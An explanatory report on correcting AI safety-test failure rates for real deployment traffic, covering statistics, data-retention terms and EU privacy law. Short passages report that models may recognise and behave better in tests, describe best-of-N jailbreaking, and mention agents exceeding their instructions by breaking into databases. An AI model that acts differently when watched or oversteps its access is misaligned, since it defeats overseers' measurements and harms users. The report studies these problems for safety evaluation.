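# Privacy limits on using deployment logs to correct AI safety tests

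## Why safety test results need correcting for real traffic

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for unsafe behaviour before releasing it. Testers send the model a set of prompts, and a grader, usually a second language model with written instructions, decides whether each response shows a defined failure, such as help with a violent crime or encouragement of self-harm. The model's failure rate on that set is the share of responses that show such a failure. Customers, regulators and the developer often want to know the failure rate in deployment traffic instead, meaning the conversations and tasks that users send to the model after release. The failure rates in testing and deployment can differ by a factor of several hundred.

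A log is a stored record of a conversation, including the prompt and the model's response. A developer that could read a random sample of all its logs could estimate what people ask and how often the model fails. But much of the traffic is unavailable because some business customers have contracts that forbid storage and some individuals opt out of having their chats used. Data protection law restricts what the developer may do with the rest. How well it can estimate the failure rate therefore depends on which records, or statistics about records, it may still use.

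### Tests are hard on purpose

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), safety tests serve two purposes. They stress a model in situations that almost never come up in real use, and they find out which failures will occur after release and how often. Stress testing favours difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a benchmark built around cases that earlier models handled badly and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

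*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, shows the size of the gap. It reports GPT-5.4's failure rates on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and in the part of ChatGPT's traffic that the researchers could examine.

| Failure | Rate on challenging prompts | Rate in deployment traffic | Test rate ÷ deployment rate |
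|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.1102% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | 0 |

If every ratio were 300, a developer could divide by 300 and be done. They run from 60 to over 1,200, and for non-violent wrongdoing the test found nothing while real users met the failure about once in 9,000 responses. The challenging prompts were not much better at showing the direction of change from one model to the next. Among 13 cases where the deployment rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, they pointed the right way in seven. (Three of the six misses concern extremism, where the test recorded no failures for any model and so could not point either way.)

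Test results sometimes come close to those from real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, in GPT-4o and its successor. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. In a random sample of live responses, sycophancy fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The results were probably close partly because the fixed messages resembled real traffic. But OpenAI gave only the relative change in live use, so the actual failure rate there is unknown.

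### The failure rate as a weighted average

Let x stand for a prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation. Let q(x) be the share of deployment traffic that x makes up, and f(x) the chance that the model's response to x is a failure. (It is a chance because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.) The failure rate in deployment is

r = Σ q(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all prompts. A test takes its prompts from some other mix, p(x), and its result is an estimate of

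t = Σ p(x) f(x).

The failure rate in real traffic, r, can differ from the failure rate in testing, t, even if the model is the same. The gap is r − t = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] f(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of input x in the tests and in real traffic, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on x. The gap is zero if the two mixes are the same or if the model is equally likely to fail on every input. Otherwise, it is zero only if the differences happen to cancel out. The difference between p and q is called distribution shift.

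Nobody can write out q(x) for every prompt to a service with millions of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes training 81 models on real user prompts and testing them on prompts from shifted settings, and notes that the shift is hard even to define for text on this scale. The usual workaround is to sort prompts into categories. The formula stays the same, but q becomes the category share, which is the fraction of traffic in that category, and f becomes the average failure rate within it.

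Take an invented model with three categories of use.

| Category | Failure rate f | Test mix p | Deployment mix q | p × f | q × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.01% | 20% | 60% | 0.0020% | 0.0060% |
| General advice | 0.02% | 30% | 38% | 0.0060% | 0.0076% |
| Mental-health crisis | 0.40% | 50% | 2% | 0.2000% | 0.0080% |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | **0.208%** | **0.0216%** |

The same model, with the same three failure rates, produces 2,080 failures per million responses in the test and 216 in deployment. Crisis conversations account for 96% of the failures in the test and 37% of those in deployment.

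The testers oversampled crisis conversations because a random sample would contain too few crisis failures to learn from. A random sample of 10,000 deployment prompts would contain about 200 crisis conversations and, on average, 0.8 crisis failures. The same number of prompts in the test mix contains 5,000 crisis conversations and about 20 failures. Oversampling makes it possible to measure f where it matters most, but it also makes the total a poor estimate of r.

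It can even rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose a successor brings the crisis rate down to 0.30% but lets the coding rate rise to 0.03%. Its test result improves, from 0.208% to 0.162%, while its failure rate in deployment gets worse, from 0.0216% to 0.0316%. (A developer might still prefer the successor, since r counts every failure alike and a failure in a crisis may do far more harm than one in a coding task.)

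Hard tests overstate r, but tests can also understate it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economist's model of why AI tools disappoint people who have seen their benchmark scores, illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, if users' questions are spread evenly over a subject, more of them fall in the wide gaps in a model's knowledge than a count of gaps would suggest. The argument is theoretical and uses no traffic data, but the arithmetic is the same as for p and q.

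### What a clean sample proves

Tests for rare failures often find none. At the example's deployment rate of 0.0216%, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no failures about 81% of the time. Such a sample rules out high values of r, but it does not show that r is zero.

Suppose a developer draws n responses independently and at random from deployment traffic and finds no failure. Each draw had probability r of being one, so the chance of a clean sample was (1 − r)^n, which shrinks as r grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

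(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for small medical trials, gives the exact solution, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives a form that fits in the head. The equation becomes n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small r the term ln(1 − r) is close to −r. Hence

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

Zero failures in 1,000 responses gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and zero in 10,000 gives 0.03%. The exact formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 clean trials in a row to claim that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 13,900 to claim that it is below 0.0216%. One failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of responses.

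Engineers have long used this kind of reasoning to certify equipment. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simple version assumes the same probability of failure on every run. Prompts violate that assumption, since a crisis conversation in the example is forty times as likely to go wrong as a coding task. Random sampling solves this problem because, before anyone looks at which prompt was drawn, each random draw from q has probability r of producing a failure, however much the prompts differ. The paper also considers developers who have already tuned a system to pass the test, which could well happen when the prompts are a fixed set that the developer has used before.

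So the rule holds only for the traffic sampled. If the n prompts came from a test mix, 3/n bounds t. If they came from the logs of users who agreed to share them, 3/n bounds the rate among those users, and the people who declined may ask for different things. Drug safety has the same restriction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that n is the number of patients studied, and that the rule can be applied separately to subgroups such as an age band. For the invented model, 10,000 clean responses from deployment give an overall bound of 0.03%, but only about 200 of them are crisis conversations, so the bound for that category is 1.5%.

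A result of zero failures also depends on how well the grader detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of drug trials to ask how thorough the detection methods were before they treat a report of zero adverse effects as reassuring. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Some failures are also too rare to detect at any practical sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million clean conversations would support an upper bound of three in a million, which is thirty times the true rate.

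### Three corrections and the access each needs

A developer whose test mix differs from its traffic can either sample from the traffic itself or adjust the test results by arithmetic.

The direct way to estimate r is replay. The developer takes a random sample of logged prompts, discards the old responses, has the new model answer the same prompts and grades its answers. Because the logged prompts already occur in the proportions q, the plain average of the grades estimates r. Deployment simulation, the method Williams and colleagues used, is based on replay. Replay requires the full text of each conversation up to the response, because a topic label doesn't give the new model a prompt to answer.

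Item weighting keeps the test and changes how much each result counts. Multiplying and dividing by p in the formula gives

r = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] f(x),

so a test result on prompt x should count with weight q(x)/p(x). In the example a coding result gets a weight of 3, a general-advice result about 1.27 and a crisis result 0.04. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that the weighted average is unbiased on two conditions. Every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment must have some chance of occurring in the test, since no weight can rescue a result that does not exist. And the weights must be right, when in practice they are usually unknown and somebody has to estimate them.

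To estimate the weights, the developer needs features of individual records, such as a conversation's language, length and topic, whether the model used tools, and perhaps an embedding (a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a text). Separate totals for each feature are not enough if the weight depends on how the features combine, for example if a long crisis conversation in Portuguese has its own weight. Once the developer has the features for each record, it no longer needs the text.

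Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. In a test of 1,000 prompts with the example's mix, a single coding failure with its weight of 3 adds 0.3% to the estimate, about fourteen times the true r. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose reducing this kind of noise by combining a small number of reliable labels with automatic scores on every test item. They derive a version for deployment-weighted results, but their experiments cover only accuracy within groups of benchmark questions, so its value for rare safety failures is still theoretical.

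Category reweighting, which survey statisticians call post-stratification, is the coarse form of the same idea. The developer measures a failure rate for each category on the test, multiplies it by that category's share of deployment traffic and adds up the products, as in the last column of the example. This requires only aggregate counts from the traffic. In the example, using traffic shares of 60%, 38% and 2% changes the estimate from a misleading 0.208% to 0.0216%. Those shares could come from a published table, even one with noise added under differential privacy to protect individuals. However, the developer needs to estimate small shares carefully. If crisis conversations made up 4% of traffic instead of 2%, and general advice 36% instead of 38%, r would be 0.0292%, about a third higher.

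### The assumption behind reweighting

Item weighting and category reweighting both take f from the test. They correct the mix of prompts but assume that the chance of failure is the same in test and deployment, for each prompt in item weighting and for each category in category reweighting. This is the assumption of covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency while the outcome for any given input stays the same. Gogolashvili and colleagues trace the term to the statistician Shimodaira in 2000.

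The assumption can fail even for a single prompt. OpenAI ran its main GPT-6 Astra content tests without the system-level safeguards used in deployment, so f in those tests describes the model alone. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real users, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, weighting by q/p will not reveal the difference.

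The assumption is stronger for a category, because each category contains its own mix of prompts. Suppose the testers in the example took their crisis prompts from conversations in which an earlier model had failed, and that the failure rate in ordinary crisis conversations is 0.05%, not 0.40%. Then r is 0.0146%, and the corrected figure of 0.0216% is too high by almost half, even though all three category shares are right. Finer categories would help, but each count would then cover fewer people.

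Replay doesn't need to take f from the test, because it produces fresh responses to real prompts, though the replayed setting still has to match the live one. Privacy rules block replay before they block other corrections. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them, so it has nothing to replay. A user's refusal can also bar the provider from using text it still stores. Features of single records may fall under the same restrictions as the text they describe. Aggregate counts disclose much less about any one person, and a provider may be able to collect them where it can keep nothing else. Privacy rules therefore determine which correction is possible for each part of the traffic, and which assumption the developer has to accept. If the developer has only counts, the example's 0.0216% is correct only if real crisis conversations fail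 at the tested rate of 0.40%, which the developer can't check from the counts.

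## What retention settings and enterprise contracts remove from view

Storing a conversation, reading it and training on it are separate acts. Replay requires the right to run a new model on stored text, but involves little human reading and no training. Yet the privacy setting most consumers come across is about training, and for many it is the closest they get to choosing whether their chats are replayed.

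The table gives the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic. The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts. The API rows come mainly from OpenAI's guide to its API data controls and two Anthropic help pages, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *Covered Models*, as they stood in late 2026. The rows marked 2025 follow the companies' terms of that year. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's name for its most capable models, which carry extra rules, and ZDR stands for zero data retention.

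| Way of using the model | How long the developer keeps the text | Who may read it | Training | What outlasts deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats (2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff, for abuse, support and legal matters | Yes, unless the user switches it off | De-identified copies; text held for security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT, Temporary Chat (2025) | Up to 30 days | Authorised staff, for abuse | No | Text held for security or legal reasons |
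| Claude, consumer plans (2025) | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Staff, if flagged or sent as feedback | Only if the user allows it | Flagged text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (2025) | For a period the customer sets | Staff, for incidents, recovery and legal demands | Not by default | Text the law requires |
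| OpenAI API, standard | Abuse logs up to 30 days; some features until the customer deletes | Open to human review | Only if the customer opts in | Text needed by law or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | Not after processing, for eligible features | Nobody | Only if the customer opts in | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic API, ZDR, other models | Not kept, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Nobody, where nothing is kept | Only with permission | Safety classifier results |
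| Claude Covered Models, business use | At least 30 days by default | A few approved reviewers, chiefly for flagged text | Only with permission | Flagged text; text the law requires |

### Consumer settings

ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's new chats. Under the 2025 terms, turning it off did not shorten retention, and chats stayed in the user's history and on OpenAI's servers until the user deleted them. The consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025 linked retention to training. If a user allows training, Anthropic may also keep their chats for up to five years. If the user refuses, the 30-day rule still applies, so the text can disappear sooner.

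Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of the user's history and OpenAI's training data, but OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Some people presumably use it for subjects that a safety researcher would want to sample, such as health or a crisis at home. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to the consumer plans. So the text of consumer chats usually exists for a while, and the developer is limited mostly by its promises about how it will use that text.

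### Business plans and the API

Business customers start from the opposite default. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic promises the same for its enterprise data. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can also set how long OpenAI retains their data.

OpenAI still stores a good deal of text from the standard API, in two forms. Abuse monitoring logs, kept for up to 30 days, may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text by type of risk). "Application state" is the data a feature needs in order to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation, and some of it stays until the customer deletes it. Customers approved for Modified Abuse Monitoring have their content kept out of the abuse logs but can still use features that store data.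 Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also turns off the storage of responses.

A developer can replay a 30-day log through a new model only if the model is ready within the month. To compare models released six months apart, it would have to draw a fresh sample for each, so the traffic would differ as well as the model. It is less clear whether OpenAI may replay these logs at all. OpenAI says it keeps them to enforce its policies and mitigate harmful use, and its promise covers using the data to "train or improve" models. Measuring a model's failure rate is not training, but a developer that finds a high rate will normally improve the model. The guide has no separate rule for evaluation.

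Zero data retention (ZDR) covers less than its name suggests. At OpenAI, it requires the company's approval and applies only to eligible features. OpenAI may still store text from batch jobs, uploaded files, fine-tuning and saved conversations when a customer has ZDR. At Anthropic, ZDR covers eligible APIs, products that run on the customer's API key, and the coding tool Claude Code on Enterprise plans. It doesn't cover Claude's ordinary chat window, so one bank's traffic may be partly visible and partly hidden, depending on which product each employee used. According to an apparently older version of Anthropic's help page on ZDR, the company keeps safety classifier results even under ZDR to enforce its usage policy.

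Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic says that retained data for Covered Models on Bedrock and Google Cloud stays in the cloud provider's environment. Claude Platform on AWS also runs through Amazon, but Anthropic handles its data directly. Whether Anthropic can access a conversation with the same model can therefore depend on which Amazon product the customer bought.

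The customers who ask for these terms are unrepresentative. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to want ZDR, and they ask about money, illness and legal trouble. An OpenAI API customer must also have approval for a special retention arrangement, such as ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, to store data in any region outside the United States. Customers who need European or Japanese storage are therefore more likely than American ones to be missing from the ordinary logs, and their prompts are probably less often in English.

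None of these documents gives the fraction of deployment traffic that the developer cannot examine at all. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites CNBC's report that businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so the fraction could be large. But revenue is a poor guide to it, because many business customers have no zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract and one long coding task can cost as much as thousands of short chats.

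### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. Anthropic required 30-day data retention for both. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told corporate buyers that this rule overrode their zero data retention agreements and applied on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Older Claude models stayed on the old terms.

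Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also spread over many sessions and accounts, each innocuous on its own. Anthropic argued that to find such attacks it had to keep the text long enough to analyse requests together. It also limited its staff's access to the retained conversations. By default no employee can read them, a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled route, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

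Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers mostly agreed with the security argument, but many could not accept the rule. A company that adds a vendor holding sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see particular material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and those rules don't allow access for an outside reviewer at an AI company. These customers objected to Anthropic storing and reading the data, so it made little difference to them that Anthropic would not train on it.

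OpenAI took the other side on 19 August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) affirmed that the company would keep offering ZDR and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger, citing people who probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts, and an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) likewise reports OpenAI's view that it needs context over time to detect risks. The companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the vendor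 to keep the alert.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic moved most of the way towards OpenAI's position. On 1 September, alongside Claude Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes EFS as protection equivalent to ZDR that still lets Anthropic police malicious use. Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a security group whose members come from the largest American banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. According to PYMNTS, the June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers.

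Both systems have since left the preview stage. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by Convective, a small consultancy, dates the start of PSP's phased rollout to 22 September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for that month, and by late November its API guide was referring customers to an appendix of that paper. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS entered public beta in November. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform, the version Amazon sells, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic also still offers temporary ZDR as a stopgap, and extends it to Fable 5.2, the November model, for eligible customers' internal business applications. For now, some traffic to its newest public model therefore leaves no stored text to analyse.

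OpenAI's commitment to ZDR also has conditions. In its guide, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice, and to move them to one of two other arrangements. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under "Safety Retention", which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

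### What the new systems store and report

OpenAI's announcement and Convective's account of the implementation guide together give the following sequence for a ZDR customer that uses PSP.

1. The customer's software sends a request and the model answers. Automated checks examine that exchange by itself, as they already did under plain ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a note of the location, but no copy.
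3. Automated systems examine related records together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the content, for example to appeal against a suspension.

A customer can also add its own encryption key, so that OpenAI cannot open the records with its key alone. OpenAI said in August that it was developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

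EFS keeps a fuller record by saving prompts and responses in the customer's cloud storage. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has arrived there. The customer sets the access rules and holds the keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves it from storage or through an API. The provider is not allowed to use the stored data to train models or classifiers.

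According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, and it describes no alert feed to Anthropic comparable to OpenAI's. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment. A customer there could receive a Safety Case about a Claude model without Anthropic learning anything from it.

### From alerts to a failure rate

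Suppose a ZDR customer sends a million requests in a month and the monitoring raises five alerts. The alert rate is 0.0005%, which is not the same as the failure rate.

The alerts mostly concern what users are trying to do, whereas a failure rate counts the model's responses. An attacker may well set off an alert even if the model refuses every request. An ordinary user who receives flattery, bad medical advice or an abusive reply will not, because the monitoring targets cyberattacks, weapons work and stolen credentials. If the model failed on this customer's traffic as often as Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT, a million responses would include about 630 cases of harassment, and the five alerts might not include any of them.

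The number of requests is probably the easiest part to get. OpenAI's guide classes usage statistics and billing information as "system data", which it keeps separate from customer content, and a company that charges by use has to measure use. But one alert can cover many requests. PSP and EFS exist to join requests into one pattern, so a best-of-N attack with 400 attempts might produce a single alert. Nobody could tell from that alert's category and severity whether the model failed in one of the 400 responses or in 50.

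Alerts come closer to measuring failures when they concern the model's own conduct. PSP and EFS are both meant to detect agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database that the user never asked them to open. If the alerts are genuine and reach the developer, their number sets a minimum for how often this happened. But a safety claim usually needs a maximum, which nobody can work out from the number of alerts without knowing what fraction of incidents the monitoring catches.

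False alarms are another difficulty. Gogia considered the architecture feasible and verification the hard part. Without the text, the developer can't tell whether an alert was right. The customer's security team can, but under PSP it decides whether to share what it finds.

PSP's sampling policy in step 2 could support a real estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers refer 500 of the million requests and that the policy picks 1% of the other 999,500 at random, which is 9,995. An automated grader then checks all 10,495 stored records for ordinary failures and finds 50 among the referred requests and two among the random ones. Pooling them gives 52 failures in 10,495 records, or 0.50%. But each random record represents 100 requests, so the two failures among them represent about 200. Adding the 50 referred failures gives an estimated 250 in a million, or 0.025%, which means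 the pooled figure is about twenty times too high. Calculating the correct figure requires only four counts and the sampling probability, and no employee of the developer would have to read any of the records.

Convective's account does not give the probability of selection or say whether selection is random, and neither company describes a grader for ordinary failures or a report of counts. Private Retention at OpenAI might allow something similar, since OpenAI may keep "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. EFS stores a fuller record, which would make sampling easier, but provider-side access is limited to automated safety monitoring. Customers would have to agree that such monitoring includes counting the model's everyday mistakes. Some might, because the counts would also show them how well the product works on their own traffic.

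Customers would also have to trust that the program running on their data was only a grader. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes encryption, confidential computing (processing data inside protected hardware) and remote attestation, which lets a machine prove which software it is running. He lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A developer would face that problem whenever it revised a grader or wanted to replay the stored prompts with a new model, since the model is itself a large piece of new software for the customer to approve.

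## What data protection law lets developers do with conversation logs

Suppose a developer is almost ready to release a new chatbot model. On 1 December, the developer randomly samples 10,000 of its consumer users' conversations from November, replays them through the new model and has a grader count the failures.

If some of those users live in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to every step. A chat linked to an account is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. "Processing" includes storing, retrieving and analysing that data by machine, so the law applies even if no employee reads it. For consumer chats, the developer is the controller, meaning the company that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for compliance. The analysis below relies on general rules, not on a ruling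 about this exact use, and several points are unsettled.

### Does testing fit the purpose of collection?

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not use it in a way that conflicts with them. The developer collected November's chats to answer its users. Testing a successor model is a further purpose, unless the privacy notice already covered it.

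If the privacy notice did not cover safety testing, the developer has to show that this new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The link is close because the test checks the safety of the same service, and the consequences for any one user are minimal. The nature of the data counts against the developer, because people tell chatbots things they may have told nobody else.

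Article 5 of the GDPR also provides a shortcut by treating further use for statistical purposes as compatible if the controller takes suitable safeguards. Recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, describes such purposes as ones that produce aggregate results and do not support decisions about particular people. A failure rate fits that description well, since it reduces, for example, 10,000 chats to one percentage. In 2013 the EU regulators' joint working party accepted that commercial work such as website analytics could count as statistical, though it was interpreting the directive that the GDPR later replaced. The argument would fail if the developer went on to suspend a user whose chat was in the sample, and it would be much weaker if the developer retrained the model on the failures.

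Scientific research has similar privileges. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the new research guidelines cover the conditions for further use of data, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation and secure processing environments. A study with a published method would probably qualify as research more easily than a routine check before each release.

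### Consent or legitimate interests

The developer also needs one of six legal bases, and the two realistic ones are consent and "legitimate interests". Consent must be specific and freely given, and users can withdraw it at any time. Relying on consent also limits the sample to people who agree. Legitimate interests doesn't require anyone's agreement.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its final guidance about this legal basis on 10 November 2026. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions, and the controller must assess all of them before it starts processing data.

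The first is a legitimate interest that is "lawful, clearly articulated and present and effective". Finding out how often a model encourages self-harm, before millions of people use it, should qualify.

The second is necessity, which means the developer may not process the data if it could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. Category reweighting is less intrusive, and the developer's best answer is that it uses failure rates from the test, whose prompts may be harder than real ones. Another possible alternative is to replay only the chats of users who consent. This is harder to rule out, because the developer would have to argue that other users' chats differ in ways that affect the failure rate, which is difficult to show without examining them.

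Third, the developer must weigh its interest against the users' rights, considering how the test affects them and what they could reasonably expect. The test is easier to justify because a machine does the grading, the result is a count, and other users benefit from a safer model. The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* counts against it. The Court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given the scale of Meta's data collection and its effect on them. A one-off sample of 10,000 chats is much smaller, but a regulator might still see a pre-release test as a form of product improvement.

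People can object to a company processing their data on this basis for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It's unclear whether switching off a "use my chats for training" setting counts as an objection to testing. A user who has switched it off could reasonably expect their chats not to be in the sample, whatever the wording of the setting.

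### How much data, and for how long

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. When a developer estimates a failure rate, the number of responses it needs depends on how low an upper bound it wants to establish. Zero failures in 10,000 responses gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, and lowering that bound to 0.003% takes 100,000 responses with no failures. A developer can therefore justify its sample size by recording the bound it needs, but it can't justify copying the whole month's logs in case they prove useful.

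Minimisation also applies to the contents of each record. Replay requires the earlier turns of the conversation but not the user's name, email address or payment details. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft about collecting training data from websites, advises companies to consider synthetic data before they collect anything, then to filter out unwanted categories and pseudonymise what remains. By analogy, a regulator might ask why the developer can't replay invented prompts. But as with any other test set, somebody has to check invented prompts against real traffic to know that the mix is right.

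Under the storage rule, the developer may keep the chats in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, which might be a few weeks for one test. The developer would probably like to keep the same 10,000 chats for years to compare successive models on identical prompts. Article 5 allows longer storage for research and statistics, with safeguards, but a developer that has promised users it will delete their chats within 30 days must still do so.

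### Health and other sensitive subjects

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. It also includes research and statistics, but that exception must be based on a specific EU or national law, so its availability may vary by country.

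A random sample of chats is bound to include such data. With the traffic mix from the first section's invented example, about 200 of the 10,000 chats would be mental-health crisis conversations. The Court held in the Meta case that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. An earlier case about search engines, *GC and Others*, may give some relief to companies that pick up sensitive data only incidentally. According to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*, the EDPB considers that case potentially relevant to scraping but sees no general exemption in it. A developer that advertises its chatbot for health questions would have trouble calling its health conversations incidental.

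Filtering out sensitive chats first still involves processing each chat to classify it, and it changes the measured failure rate. In the example, removing the crisis conversations lowers the rate by more than a third, from 0.0216% to 0.0139%, although the model is no safer. The law and the statistics conflict most directly here, because Article 9 protects some of the subjects where a failure does the most harm.

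### When a user asks for deletion

A user can ask the developer to erase their data, and in most cases that includes the copy in the test sample. At the example's rate, 10,000 responses contain about two failures, so losing one failed conversation could halve the estimate. Article 17 has an exception for cases where erasure would seriously impair statistical work, but losing a few records in 10,000 would rarely qualify. The developer can keep the failure count it has already calculated, since the count does not identify anyone in the sample.

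Article 11 covers controllers that can no longer tell whose data they hold. They don't have to re-identify people just to answer requests, although a user can supply details that make a match possible. A developer that removes account links from its sample may therefore be unable to find the record a user wants deleted.

### Why business customers' logs need separate permission

The developer's legal role changes when a business buys access to the model. If a hospital uses the model to draft letters to patients, for example, the hospital is the controller because it decides what the data is for. The developer is a processor, meaning that it handles personal data on the hospital's behalf, and under Article 28 it may do so only on the hospital's documented instructions.

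If the developer samples the hospital's logs to estimate the failure rate of its next model, it is using them for its own purpose, not the hospital's. This breaks the hospital's instructions, and Article 28(10) makes the developer a controller for that use, so it needs its own legal basis. The hospital also needs grounds for sharing patients' data for a new purpose. In January 2022 the French regulator, the CNIL, advised that a customer may allow a processor to reuse data only in writing and after checking that the particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose. A general clause letting the developer use data for "any internal purpose" would not meet that standard.

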